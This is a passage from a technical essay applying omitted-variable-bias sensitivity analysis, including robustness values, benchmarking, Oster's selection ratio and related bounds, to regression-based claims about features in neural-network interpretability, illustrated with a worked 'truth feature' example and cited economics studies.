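Suppose a feature has a partial R² of 0.04 and the remainder explains 10 percent of the feature's variance. Because the remainder's R²_Y is always 1, the bias is √(0.10 / 0.90) / 0.204 = 1.63 times the size of the coefficient. If the bias has the same sign as the coefficient, the true effect has the opposite sign and is 63 percent as large as the coefficient. Comparing 0.10 with the robustness value of 0.18 would wrongly suggest that the effect survives. The robustness value is still correct, but it covers only omitted variables whose two partial R² values are both below 0.18, which excludes the remainder.

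In the truth-feature example, u has an R²_D of 0.107, below the extreme threshold of 0.31, so it cannot reverse the sign of the slope. Someone who knew only that R²_D was at most 0.107 could conclude that the true slope lies between 0.50 and 1.57. The true slope is 0.50, the lower end of that range. Someone who instead assumed equal strengths, with R²_Y also at 0.107, would calculate a bias of only 0.18 and wrongly conclude that the slope was at least 0.86.

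The robustness value can still be used for questions about a particular omitted influence. Suppose a critic proposes that sentence length explains the result for the feature with a partial R² of 0.04, and that length accounts for 5 percent of the remaining variance in the logit. By the bias formula, length would then have to explain 45 percent of the feature's remaining variance to remove the effect. This answers the objection about sentence length, but other omitted influences could still be responsible for the result.

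### Outcomes with a lower ceiling

R²_Y cannot reach 1 when some of the outcome's variance comes from outside the network's state. In the earlier example with sampled answers, chance made up 36 percent of the variance. If the named concepts explain 30 percent, the rest of the network's state can explain at most 34 of the remaining 70 points, so R²_Y is at most 0.49. An omitted influence would then need an R²_D of 0.08, instead of 0.04, to overturn a claim about a feature with a partial R² of 0.04. Noise in the outcome raises this threshold but also lowers the feature's partial R², so the higher threshold is no reason to prefer sampled answers to logits.

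*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) covers studies in which every member of a group has the same value of the explanatory variable, as when a survey measures each county's exposure to rising seas and each resident's support for climate policy. Differences between residents of the same county cannot be related to the county's exposure, so they cannot bias its coefficient. In the survey Strezhnev reanalyses, only about a third of the remaining variance in attitudes was between counties. Accounting for this raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent and the extreme threshold from 0.59 to 1.83 percent.

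The same correction would suit a study that labels each statement true or false and gives the model ten wordings of it. The label and any controls shared by all ten wordings can't explain why the model's responses to them differ, even though the network's state fully determines those differences. The correction wouldn't suit a dictionary feature, because its strength usually changes with the wording.

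### Many omitted influences at once

A remainder contains thousands of directions, whereas the formula has a single r. Cinelli and Hazlett handle this by combining the omitted variables into one. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the omitted variables, with coefficients γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ in the long regression, and define

r* = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

Leaving out all the variables causes exactly the same bias as leaving out the sum r*, because they affect y only through r*. The list of variables can include squares and products, so it also covers nonlinear influences.

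By construction, r* explains as much of the outcome as the whole list does. But it usually explains less of the feature, because the γs combine the variables to best predict y, and a different combination would best predict d. Using the R²_D of the whole list therefore overstates the bias or, at best, gets it exactly right. Cinelli and Hazlett accept this because it is conservative, and for a few omitted variables the overstatement may be small.

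For a network, the resulting bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose that in the truth-feature example the remainder also contains w, a near copy of d that explains 99 percent of its remaining variance, and that the network doesn't use w after this layer. The full remainder then has an R²_D of at least 0.99, and the formula allows a bias of up to √99 × 1.546, or 15.4, on a coefficient of 1.04. The actual bias is still 0.54, because w has a coefficient of zero and r* is just 1.5u.

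Near copies of this kind are likely because a network often carries similar information at several positions and layers, and thousands of weakly related directions can together predict a feature closely. Some of the apparent prediction will also be spurious. With 10,000 inputs, 4,000 columns of random noise would explain about 40 percent of any feature's variance, and with fewer inputs than columns, a regression can usually fit the feature perfectly. Researchers should therefore estimate R²_D on inputs they did not use to fit the prediction, which removes the spurious part but leaves the real copies.

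The useful quantity is the R²_D of r*, the one combination that moves the outcome. A study of minimum wages shows how much difference this can make in real data. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, compared teenage employment in US counties where the minimum wage rose in 2007 with employment in counties where it did not. Adjusting for the counties' characteristics changed the estimated effect from −2.77 to −3.66 percent, a difference of 0.0089. They show that this difference is the product of four numbers:

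0.0089 = 0.194 (alignment) × 0.117 (trend) × 2.548 (selection) × 0.154 (scale)

The selection term measures how much the two groups of counties differ in these characteristics, and the trend term measures how well the characteristics predict changes in employment. Alignment is the correlation between the characteristics' role in separating the groups and their role in predicting those changes. The counties differed greatly, but mostly in ways that had little to do with changes in employment. If the other three terms are known and alignment is assumed to be perfect, the bias could be as large as 0.046, five times its actual size. Setting the trend term to 1 as well raises this bound to 0.39.

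In a network, researchers can look for r* directly. If the later computation is close to linear, r* is roughly the gradient times the remainder, with the feature and controls held fixed, which gives one number per input. Researchers can measure how much of the feature this number explains, but they can also add it to the regression and remove the bias, which leaves little to bound. The bound is more useful when they can't compute r*, for instance because they see only a model's outputs or because gradients describe the later computation poorly.

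### Turning the remainder into controls

Using the whole remainder as controls in the regression would include the same near copies. They would make sd(d̃) tiny, and the bias formula divides by sd(d̃). If the controls explained 99 percent of the variance of d, instead of the 16 percent that familiarity explains, sd(d̃) would fall from 0.917 to 0.1. An omitted influence of a given strength would then bias the estimate about nine times as much, unless sd(ỹ) shrank too.

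Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, ran into this problem with text. To estimate the effect of one attribute of a text with the rest held constant, they represented the rest in several ways, from simple word categories to embeddings (vectors computed by language models). In one test, they compared estimates from Reddit posts by people taking either of two weight-loss drugs with the result of a clinical trial. With embeddings from the model MPNet, some posts' estimated probability of mentioning one of the drugs was apparently so close to 0 or 1 that the weights in the analysis became extreme.

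Compressing the MPNet embeddings to 200 dimensions brought the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval, and the same was true for RoBERTa, another model. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the confidence intervals around all of the paper's own estimates were wide enough to include zero. Compression also discards information, which then becomes an omitted variable again.

Lin and colleagues also report a "robustness value", but they define it differently, using Chernozhukov and colleagues' general theory, which also covers nonlinear models. In a linear regression, their number reduces to f. For the truth feature it would be 0.67, compared with 0.48 from Cinelli and Hazlett's formula and an extreme threshold of 0.31. It can exceed 1, so it is not a share of variance. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026) presents software that runs several kinds of sensitivity analysis side by side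 but does not rank the results, because they measure different things.

### Why sampling error hardly matters

Allowing for sampling error almost halved the robustness value in the Darfur survey, which could not easily have included more people. Interpretability researchers can often record as many activations as they like, so they can make sampling error small. In the truth-feature example, the standard error of the slope on d is 1.546 / √df. With 10,000 independent inputs, this is about 0.015, and the bias of 0.54 is about 35 times larger. The slope has a t-value of 67 even though more than half of the slope is bias. Allowing for sampling error lowers the robustness value only from 0.48 to 0.47.

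Large samples also make weak results look strong. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that a t-value of 200 corresponds to a partial R² of 0.9975 with 100 degrees of freedom, but to less than 0.005 with 10 million. A dictionary feature studied on 10 million tokens could easily have a t-value that high. Even then, an omitted influence that explained all the remaining variance in the logit would need to explain only 0.4 percent of the feature's variance to remove the effect.

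In the extreme scenario, the long regression has no sampling error at all. Adding an omitted variable multiplies the standard error by

√((1 − R²_Y) / (1 − R²_D) × df / (df − 1))

which is zero when R²_Y = 1. Any sufficiently varied sample of statements, regressed on d, x and u, gives a slope on d of exactly 0.5, because the fit leaves no errors. The confidence-interval version of the robustness value therefore adds little for logits.

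Standard errors still matter for outcomes with real noise, such as sampled answers, and for small sets of hand-written prompts. Researchers should also not treat each token as a separate observation, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Cinelli and colleagues show in their sensemakr tutorial how to resample whole groups of related observations instead. For activations, each group would be a whole text.

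## Judging plausible strength by comparison with known concepts

In the truth-feature example, the extreme threshold of 31 percent supports the claim only if there is reason to think the remainder explains less than 31 percent of the feature. Researchers can't directly measure the strength of an unnamed influence, so Cinelli and Hazlett compare it with that of a measured variable, which they call benchmarking. Here, benchmarking would mean asking whether an unnamed concept could be tied to the truth feature more closely than familiarity is.

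### The formal benchmark

The comparison uses two ratios, k_D and k_Y. k_D is the share of the feature's variance that the omitted variable explains, divided by the share that the comparison concept explains. k_Y is the same ratio for the outcome's variance. Both use only the variance that the other controls leave unexplained, and k_Y also excludes the variance that the feature explains.

Let a be the comparison concept's share of the feature's variance. The omitted variable's share is then k_D × a. The bias formula needs this as a fraction of what is left once the comparison concept is in the regression too, which is 1 − a. If the omitted variable does not correlate with any of the controls, adding the comparison concept doesn't change how much variance the omitted variable explains, so

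R²_D = k_D × a / (1 − a) = k_D × f²

Here f² is a / (1 − a), the same conversion as before but applied to the comparison concept and the feature.

Familiarity correlates at 0.4 with the truth feature and is the only control, so a is 0.16 and f² is 0.16 / 0.84 = 0.19. An omitted concept that correlates with the feature as strongly as familiarity does has k_D = 1 and R²_D = 0.19. Even if it explains all the remaining variance in the logit, the bias is at most √(0.19 / 0.81) × 1.546 = 0.75, so the true slope lies between 0.29 and 1.79. The slope can reach zero only if k_D is at least 0.31 / 0.19, or about 1.6. The actual omitted influence, u, has a k_D of 0.09 / 0.16 = 0.56, and the true slope of 0.50 is inside the range.

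Because k_D compares squared correlations, a factor of 1.6 requires a correlation only about 1.3 times as large. An omitted concept would reach that factor if its correlation with the feature were 0.51, compared with 0.40 for familiarity.

Cinelli and Hazlett derive a similar limit on R²_Y from k_Y, and their software sets k_Y equal to k_D by default. This default is a poor choice for a logit. With both ratios at 1, R²_Y would be at most 0.38 and the slope at least 0.57, which excludes the true value of 0.50. Setting k_Y to 1 implies that u matters no more to the output than familiarity does, but the true k_Y is about 3.3. Researchers should instead set R²_Y to 1, as in the extreme scenario, and use the comparison only for R²_D.

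### Why the observed values are too small

Cinelli and Hazlett show that using the comparison concept's observed partial R² values directly, without the conversion, can fail even when the researcher is right about how strong the omitted variable is. They call this shortcut informal benchmarking.

In their simulation, d and y are each the sum of x, z and independent noise, all with variance 1, and d has no effect on y. A researcher who cannot observe z regresses y on d and x and gets a slope of 0.5 on d, which is entirely bias. Suppose the researcher correctly assumes that z is as strong as x. The observed partial R² of x is 0.33 with d and 0.10 with y. Adjusting for an omitted variable with those values would reduce the slope only to 0.31. The correct values for z are 0.50 and 0.33, and adjusting with them brings the slope to zero.

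The value for d is too small because x explains a third of the variance of d, and z explains another third, which is half of what x leaves. The value for y is too small because, among cases with the same d, a higher x tends to go with a lower z, which hides part of the influence of x on y. For a logit, only the error in the value for d matters if R²_Y is already 1. For the truth feature, using 0.16 instead of 0.19 would raise the lower end of the range from 0.29 to 0.36.

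The gap widens as the comparison concept gets stronger. If that concept explained half of the feature's variance, an equally strong, uncorrelated concept would explain the other half, so R²_D would be 1 and there would be no bound.

### Which concept to compare with

The conclusion can depend almost entirely on which known influence is used for comparison. In the Darfur survey, an omitted influence as strong as gender would reduce the estimated effect of injury from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.030. In the extreme scenario, the influence would remove the effect only if it were more than twice as closely tied to injury as gender is. But Cinelli and colleagues also compare with the respondent's home village. An influence only a tenth as strong as village would reduce the estimate to 0.02, and one a fifth as strong would make it negative.

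Cinelli and Hazlett consider an influence that strong unlikely, because some villages suffered far more violence than others and the regression already controls for village. They also warn that a researcher who did not have to defend the comparison could pick a weak variable and make almost any result look robust.

### Leaving out one concept at a time

Interpretability researchers rarely know enough about a network to defend one comparison concept, but they often have labels for many. They could use all of them, in a procedure that is a proposal here and not an established method:

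1. Regress the feature on every named concept except one. Then add the missing concept and record a, the share of the remaining variance it explains, on inputs not used to fit the regression.
2. Convert a to f², which is the R²_D of an unnamed concept tied to the feature just as closely.
3. Repeat this for each named concept, and compare the spread of f² values with the extreme threshold.

If the largest f² among 20 named concepts were 0.05 and the threshold were 0.31, an unnamed concept would have to be more than six times as strong as the strongest named one to remove the effect. If several of the named concepts had f² values above 0.31, the regression would offer little support for the claim.

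The spread also gives a rough estimate of how likely an unnamed concept is to be more closely tied to the feature than all 20 named ones. If the unnamed concept were a random draw from the same population, the chance would be 1 in 21. But a remainder probably contains many concepts. With 50 unnamed ones drawn the same way, the chance that at least one is more closely tied than all 20 is 50 in 70, or 71 percent.

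Several moderate influences can also add up. Two unnamed concepts could have a joint R²_D of 0.38, which is above the threshold, if each were tied to the truth feature as closely as familiarity is and they were uncorrelated with familiarity and with each other. Researchers should therefore leave out groups of concepts as well as single ones. For each group, as for the remainder, they should measure how closely the feature varies with the group's combined contribution to the logit.

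Researchers could first validate the procedure on small networks whose features they built in themselves. In a real network, they could hide one named concept, set the yardstick using the others, and check whether the resulting range contains the slope they get when they restore the hidden concept. This would cover only concepts people already know. A harder test would use unlabelled dictionary features, or the gradient-based estimate of the remainder's contribution, and count how often their R²_D exceeds the largest f² from the named concepts.

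### Known concepts may be a biased sample

The random-draw assumption is doubtful because people choose which concepts to label. The yardstick could be too strict, since researchers tend to label concepts they already suspect of varying with the feature. It could also be far too lenient, since the concepts most closely tied to a feature are often the hardest to tell apart from it. In a dataset of simple facts, nearly every true statement is also commonly believed, so a researcher may never think to label "commonly believed" separately. If that concept's correlation with the truth feature were 0.9, its k_D relative to familiarity would be about 5.

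*Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Popdonchev, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, simulated what happens when the omitted variable is stronger than the benchmark. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 observations, five observed variables and one hidden one, and the thesis used the widest bound that any observed variable gave. When the hidden variable was weak, the bound contained the true bias in nearly every trial. The share of trials in which it did so fell below 95 percent when the hidden variable had about 80 percent of the observed variables' strength, and to 29 percent when they were equally strong. The thesis appears to use plain partial R² values without converting them to f², which would explain why the bound failed before the hidden variable became stronger than the observed ones.

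The standard statistics did not show that the bound was failing. The robustness value and the feature's partial R² both rose, because the hidden variable inflated the estimated effect as it grew stronger. Popdonchev recommends reporting results for k of 1, 2, 3 and 5 instead of 1 alone. For the truth feature, with R²_Y at 1, the lower end of the range is 0.29 for k_D = 1, −0.18 for 2 and −0.75 for 3, so the sign of the slope is secure only for k_D = 1, the most favourable of these assumptions.

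### When the omitted concept correlates with the controls

The formula for R²_D assumes that the omitted variable is unrelated to the controls, but concepts in text usually vary together. *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis* (Basu, 2023) argued that the method fails without this assumption, because the comparison then gives a lower limit on R²_D when the researcher needs an upper one.

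The truth-feature example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an unnamed concept z has the same correlation with the feature as familiarity does, 0.4, so that k_D seems to be 1. If z's correlation with familiarity is −0.5, the two partly mask each other's link to the feature. Controlling for familiarity removes this masking, and R²_D is 0.57 instead of 0.19. The slope could then be anywhere from −0.75 to 2.82. If the correlation between z and familiarity were +0.5, R²_D would be only 0.06.

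Basu's revised paper, *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023), is less severe. It explains that the bound still holds if the researcher compares only the part of the omitted variable that the controls do not predict. This part is uncorrelated with the controls by construction, and it causes all of the bias. But its strength is hard to judge. In the Darfur survey, it might be the part of wealth that gender, age, occupation, household size, past voting and village do not predict, and few people have intuitions about that. In the example with the negative correlation, the unpredicted part of z has a k_D of 3, although z itself seems no stronger than familiarity. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert and colleagues, 2022) also studies omitted variables that are related to the controls.

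Basu points out that the verdict can also depend on whether researchers measure the comparison variable's strength before or after accounting for the other controls. In data on smoking during pregnancy and birth weight, with the mother's schooling as the comparison, R²_D is 2.9 percent when measured before and 1.9 percent when measured after. The extreme threshold of 2.3 percent falls between the two, so researchers should report both figures.

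Basu finds a similar reversal in the Darfur survey, but it comes from the decision rule. Under the first method, an influence as strong as gender has an R²_Y of 26 percent. Because this exceeds the robustness value of 13.9 percent, Basu concludes that the influence might remove the effect. But its R²_D is only 0.3 percent, so by the bias formula it would leave an estimate of 0.080, slightly more than the 0.075 left under the second method.

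### Whether anyone can judge plausibility

Statisticians have not solved this problem either. In their 2025 survey of open problems, Cinelli and colleagues call judging plausibility one of the most challenging parts of a sensitivity analysis, and they list using subject knowledge to judge it as an open challenge. Their example of a clear success is a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer. Sceptics had suggested that a gene might cause both. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which most experts found implausible.

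Nobody has comparable experience of what varies with a feature inside a network, but researchers know something about the inputs because they often write or select them. If they balance true and false statements for familiarity, length and topic, they have reason to expect the feature to be only weakly associated with those concepts, and they can check whether it is.

In reply to such doubts, Cinelli and Hazlett say that a sensitivity analysis cannot settle whether a strong enough influence exists, but it gives both sides something definite to argue about. If a researcher claims that no unnamed concept is more than 1.6 times as closely tied to the truth feature as familiarity is, others can dispute that claim. A critic who suspects "commonly believed" has to argue that this concept explains at least 31 percent of the variance in the truth feature that familiarity leaves unexplained, not just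 that some confounding is possible. Anyone with access to the network can then test whether it does by labelling the statements for common belief and recording the activations.

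## What changes in a coefficient reveal about omitted concepts

Benchmarking compares an unnamed influence with a named concept. Many researchers use a simpler test, in which they run a regression without controls and then with them. If the coefficient hardly changes, they conclude that further controls would not change it much either. An interpretability researcher could do the same with the truth feature by adding labels for familiarity, length and topic as controls and checking whether the coefficient stays the same.

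In *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, Oster (2016) collected 76 results from 27 well-cited economics papers that tested whether a coefficient stayed steady when controls were added. Only two of the papers mentioned how much of the outcome the controls explained. Without that information, readers can't rule out that a coefficient stayed steady only because the controls were poor.

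In the truth-feature example, controlling for familiarity lowers the slope from 1.35 to 1.04 and raises R² from 0.42 to 0.54. If only a tenth of the variance in the familiarity labels reflected real familiarity, controlling for them would lower the slope only to 1.32. The coefficient would seem much more stable, but R² would barely rise, to 0.43, and nearly all of the bias would remain.

### From stability to an estimate of the bias

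Controls, even good ones, can tell us about omitted variables only if the two are alike in some way. Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005), in *Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables*, proposed an assumption called equal selection while studying whether Catholic high schools in the United States get better results than public ones. Families who choose Catholic schools differ from other families in ways that surveys only partly record. Equal selection is roughly the assumption that the part of the outcome due to unrecorded variables has the same relationship with attending a Catholic school as the part due to recorded ones. One can justify it by assuming that the recorded variables are a random draw from all those that matter, and that there are too many for any one to dominate.

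Among students who had attended Catholic schools in eighth grade, Catholic high schools appeared to raise the chance of graduating by 8 percentage points and of attending a four-year college by 15. If selection on unrecorded variables were as strong as selection on recorded ones, the effects would fall to 5 points for graduation and 2 or 3 for college. Altonji and colleagues thought that selection on unrecorded variables was probably weaker than that, so they treated these figures as lower bounds. It would have to be 3.55 times as strong as selection on recorded variables to account for the whole graduation effect, and 1.43 times as strong to account for the whole college effect.

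Oster extended this idea into a formula for the adjusted coefficient. Let W₁ be the controls' combined contribution to the outcome in the long regression, and W₂ the omitted variables' contribution. In the truth-feature example, W₁ is x and W₂ is 1.5u. The selection ratio δ is the number that satisfies

cov(d, W₂) / var(W₂) = δ × cov(d, W₁) / var(W₁)

For the truth feature, the left side is 0.45 / 2.25 = 0.2 and the fraction on the right is 0.4, so δ is 0.5. Even though δ is only 0.5, u causes slightly more bias than familiarity. When the regression omits both, u adds 0.45 to the slope and familiarity adds 0.40. The ratio is lower for u because W₂ has more variance.

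The adjusted coefficient is approximately

β* ≈ β̃ − δ(β̊ − β̃)(R_max − R̃) / (R̃ − R̊)

The symbols are:

- β̊ and R̊ are the coefficient and R² without controls.
- β̃ and R̃ are the coefficient and R² with controls.
- R_max is the R² that the regression would have if it also included the omitted variables.

With δ = 1, the formula assumes the coefficient keeps moving at the same rate per unit of R² until R² reaches R_max. Adding familiarity lowered the coefficient by 0.314 and raised R² by 0.119. If R_max is 1, R² can rise by another 0.462, which is 3.87 times the first rise. The coefficient should therefore fall by another 3.87 × 0.314 = 1.22, from 1.04 to −0.18. The formula also gives −0.18 with the bad familiarity labels, because the coefficient moves less but R² also rises less.

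The true slope is 0.50, so assuming equal selection gives the wrong sign. With the correct δ of 0.5, the formula gives 0.43. The remaining error arises because the formula is an approximation that is exact only under restrictive conditions, such as δ = 1 with a single control. Oster's exact method solves a cubic equation, and one of its solutions for δ = 0.5 is the true slope, 0.50.

Researchers often report the δ at which the effect disappears. For the truth feature it is 0.90, and the approximation gives 0.85. Economists usually require a δ of at least 1, so this result would fail their test even though the true slope is positive.

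Oster tested the method on survey data about education and wages, hiding some of the variables from a regression whose true coefficient was known. The bounds contained the true coefficient in 89 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for ordinary confidence intervals. But Oster hid the variables at random, which is close to equal selection.

### The choice of ceiling

Economists usually set R_max either to 1 or to 1.3 times the R² of the regression with controls. Oster suggests the lower value because outcomes such as wages contain noise that no omitted variable could explain. With a multiple of 1.3, at least 90 percent of the results in a sample of randomised studies would survive the adjustment, compared with about 45 percent of the non-randomised results. For the truth feature, the same multiple gives an R_max of 0.70 and an adjusted slope of 0.61.

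| | R_max = 0.70 | R_max = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 (the true value) | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| δ = 1 | 0.61 | −0.18 |

The estimate of 0.61 is fairly close to the true slope only because a ceiling that is too low partly offsets a δ that is too high. The multiple of 1.3 comes from published economics experiments and has no connection with neural networks. A network's state determines its logits exactly, so the right ceiling for a logit difference is 1. Only noisy outcomes, such as sampled answers, need a lower one.

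A ceiling of 1 has a cost, because in a linear regression the unexplained part also contains any curved effects of the named concepts. For example, replace u in the truth-feature example with a curved effect of d itself:

y = 0.5d + x + 1.5(d² − 1)/√2

If d and x are jointly normal, the curved term doesn't correlate with either of them, so the slope on d, controlling for x, is an unbiased 0.5. But the linear regression explains only 42 percent of the variance, and with δ = 1 and a ceiling of 1, the formula adjusts the slope to −0.57 because it treats the curvature as an unnamed concept that relates to d as familiarity does. Researchers should therefore include any squares and products they have reason to expect before attributing the remaining variance to unnamed concepts.

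### Small selection ratios that reverse the sign

The cubic equation can have up to three solutions. For the truth feature, δ = 0.5 is consistent with a slope of 0.5 or 5.5. In the second case, familiarity would lower y by 1 per unit instead of raising it by 1, and a much stronger omitted influence would hide most of the feature's effect. Both cases produce the same regressions on d and x. Oster excludes the second by assuming that the omitted variables have not reversed the sign of the covariance between the feature and the controls' combined contribution.

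Masten and Poirier (2023), in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that these extra solutions undermine the usual way of reporting δ. As δ passes 1, a solution can jump from a very large positive value to a very large negative one without passing through zero. Reversing the sign may therefore take a much smaller δ than making the coefficient exactly zero. They prove that the smallest δ that allows a reversal is never above 1, however robust the result looks by the usual standard.

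Their main example is a study of 229 German towns, which found that towns with more clubs and associations had higher rates of entry into the Nazi party. Adding controls moved the estimate only from 0.16 to 0.17. Reducing the estimate to zero would take a δ of −32, but a δ of 0.586 is enough to make it negative, with an ordinary magnitude.

For the truth feature, both thresholds are 0.90, but the result at δ = 1 is still fragile. At δ = 0.99 the possible slopes are −0.16 and 199, and at δ = 1.01 they are −0.20 and −194. Oster's assumption about signs excludes 199 but not −194. In a survey of 31 papers from five leading journals, Masten and Poirier found that 13 reported an adjusted coefficient, and 11 of those used only δ = 1.

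They propose reporting the smallest δ that reverses the sign, together with a limit M on how large the bias could be. If the bias in the German study is at most twice the estimate, this δ rises from 0.586 to 0.676 with a ceiling of 1, and to 2.8 with Oster's lower ceiling. The result is therefore much more robust under Oster's ceiling, but that convention doesn't suit logits.

Masten and Poirier used 58 regressions from 31 papers, all of which pass the usual test with a ceiling of 1, to test how much this criticism matters in practice. For at least half of the regressions, the δ that makes the coefficient zero also rules out a sign reversal only if the bias is assumed to be no larger than the estimate, which already assumes that the sign is right. But a weaker claim often holds. For the median regression, δ can be as high as about 1.05 without reversing the sign, as long as the bias is less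 than about 50 times the estimate.

The most extreme solutions arise when the controls and omitted variables together almost determine the feature. This is normal in a network, because the rest of the state often contains near copies of the feature. But a slope of −194 would also require a huge influence elsewhere in the network that almost exactly cancels the feature's effect. Researchers can use gradients to set a realistic value for M, since gradients roughly measure how strongly the logit responds to the feature.

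### When controls correlate with omitted concepts

Oster's formula also assumes that the omitted variables don't correlate with the controls. When they do, researchers can keep the formula by redefining W₂ as the part of the omitted contribution that the controls don't predict, and W₁ as everything the controls do predict. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier show that δ = 1 then no longer represents equal selection, because the redefinition assigns everything the controls and omitted variables share to the controls. When there are many variables and a random half are observed, δ can approach any number.

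They tested this on data about the American frontier and modern voting. They treated 22 recorded variables as if no others existed, then calculated the selection ratio and their own ratio, r_X, for every way of observing 19, 11 or 3 of them. Both ratios should usually be below 1 when most variables are observed and above 1 when most are hidden.

| Variables observed | δ is at most 1 in size | r_X is at most 1 |
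|---|---|---|
| 19 of 22 | 28.7% | 99.2% |
| 11 of 22 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 of 22 | 49.5% | 0.8% |

The results for δ go in the wrong direction. The 50 percent for r_X is automatic, because swapping the observed and hidden halves turns r_X into 1/r_X. But the values of r_X were also close together, with the middle half of them between 0.86 and 1.16, compared with 0.47 and 2.28 for δ.

To define r_X, regress the feature on the controls and omitted variables together. Then

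r_X = sd(part due to omitted variables) / sd(part due to controls)

For the truth feature, this is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Let P be the feature's partial R² with the outcome (0.31) and a the share of the feature's variance that the controls explain (0.16). The slope keeps its sign as long as r_X is below

√(P / (a/(1 − a) + P)) = √(0.31 / (0.19 + 0.31)) = 0.79

The true value of 0.75 is just below this threshold, so it is correct to conclude that the slope is positive. If r_X is at most 0.75, the slope lies between 0.16 and 1.92. This range is wide because it allows any correlation between familiarity and the omitted influence. It also allows the omitted influence to explain all the remaining variance in the outcome, so it can be used for logits without choosing R_max.

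The threshold for r_X is always below 1, so researchers cannot use 1 as a pass mark. For the truth feature, the slope could take any value once r_X reaches 0.92. Researchers need some other guide to plausible values of r_X, which they could get by hiding each named concept in turn and calculating its r_X relative to the others.

Concepts in text usually correlate with one another, so r_X is a better choice than δ. The extreme threshold from the robustness analysis is also valid with correlated concepts, but it doesn't compare omitted influences with named ones. Oster's formula is reasonable when researchers have designed the inputs so that the controls are nearly unrelated to anything they might have left out.

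### Controls that make the bias worse

It is natural to think that an extra control can at worst do nothing. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, show that it can increase the bias, even if the control is a genuine confounder. If a control has correlation ρ with the feature and none with the omitted influence, including it removes any bias due to the control itself, but multiplies the remaining bias by

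1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, the factor is 5.26. The control removes most of the feature's variation, so the omitted influence accounts for a larger share of what remains.

This is a serious risk with dictionary features, because many of them resemble one another. In the truth-feature example, let w be a feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with d and none with x or u, and that the network doesn't use. Adding w to the regression on d and x leaves only 20 percent of the variance of d, so the slope becomes

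0.5 + 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.75

The bias has risen from 0.54 to 2.25. R² has also risen, from 0.54 to 0.72, although w has no effect on the output. Knowing w and x makes it easier to infer u from d, which improves the prediction but makes the slope more biased. Applying Oster's approximation with δ = 1 and a ceiling of 1 to the change from 1.35 to 2.75 gives 4.1, which is even further from the true value. The threshold for r_X, however, falls from 0.79 to 0.35, which clearly indicates that the new regression is more fragile.

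Adding a control can also increase the total bias by removing a bias that was cancelling another. If familiarity lowered y by 1 per unit instead of raising it, the slope without controls would be 0.55, close to the true 0.50. Controlling for familiarity would raise it to 1.04. Steiner and Kim find that when two influences cause biases of opposite signs, controlling for the observed one always increases the total bias if the omitted one causes more than half as much bias. A badly measured control may then add less bias than a well-measured one. If the familiarity labels were half noise, the slope would rise only to 0.77.

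A large change in the coefficient after adding a control doesn't show that the new estimate is better than the old one. Researchers should choose controls that are likely to affect the output, and be wary of those that correlate closely with the feature but are unlikely to affect the output.

### Following a feature through larger dictionaries

Dictionaries let us add hundreds of controls without naming them in advance. One could keep the truth feature fixed, add features from increasingly large dictionaries as controls, and plot the truth feature's slope against the R² on new inputs. This proposal relies on the same assumptions as Oster's formula. Drawing a line through two points on the plot and extending it to R² = 1 gives the estimated slope for δ = 1.

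In a favourable case, larger dictionaries capture more and more of u, and the part they have captured relates to d in the same way as the part they have missed:

| Controls | R² | Slope on d | Line extended to R² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.54 | 1.04 | – |
| Familiarity and half of u | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Familiarity and 90 percent of u | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The slope is very unstable, but the extended line gives the true value once there are two points. Suppose instead that the dictionary first learns a half of u that is unrelated to d. R² rises from 0.54 to 0.80, while the slope stays at 1.04 and the extended line is flat, even though more than half of the slope is bias.

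The second case is a danger because dictionaries are trained to reconstruct activations, so they tend to learn common and strong features first, whether or not those features relate to truth. Some influences may never appear. Engels and colleagues found that part of the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew.

A convincing case for stability would need an R² close to 1 on new inputs and a slope that stays nearly the same across several dictionary sizes and training runs. A high R² by itself reduces the bias that an omitted influence can cause. An influence that explains a given share of the feature's remaining variance could cause only about a third as much bias in the last row of the table as in the first. Researchers should also report how much of the feature's variance the controls leave unexplained, because controls that nearly copy the feature can raise R²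 while making the bias worse.

Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, uses a robustness radius to measure whether a slope stays "nearly the same". The radius is the smallest distance b for which a statistical test does not reject the claim that every alternative coefficient lies within b of the main one. It allows for sampling error and for correlations between the estimates. But the radius is the lower end of a confidence interval for the largest gap, so noisy estimates can make it small even when the real gaps are large. Prallon designed it to compare regressions that researchers can run, so linking it to omitted variables takes further assumptions.

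Comparing the slopes is harder when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose half of the statements are true, half of the true ones are about geography, and being true always raises y by 1. In the small dictionary, a single feature equals 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and its slope is 1. The larger dictionary has one feature for true statements about geography and another for all other true statements. A researcher who follows only the geography feature gets a slope of 0.67, because the statements where that feature is 0 include other true ones. The slope falls by a third even though the omitted influences have not changed.

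With both narrow features in the regression, each has a slope of 1. If truth had a stronger effect for geography, the slopes would differ, but the difference would be real and not a sign of bias. If both are added as controls for the original feature, its slope cannot be estimated, because they add up to it exactly and leave it no variation of its own.

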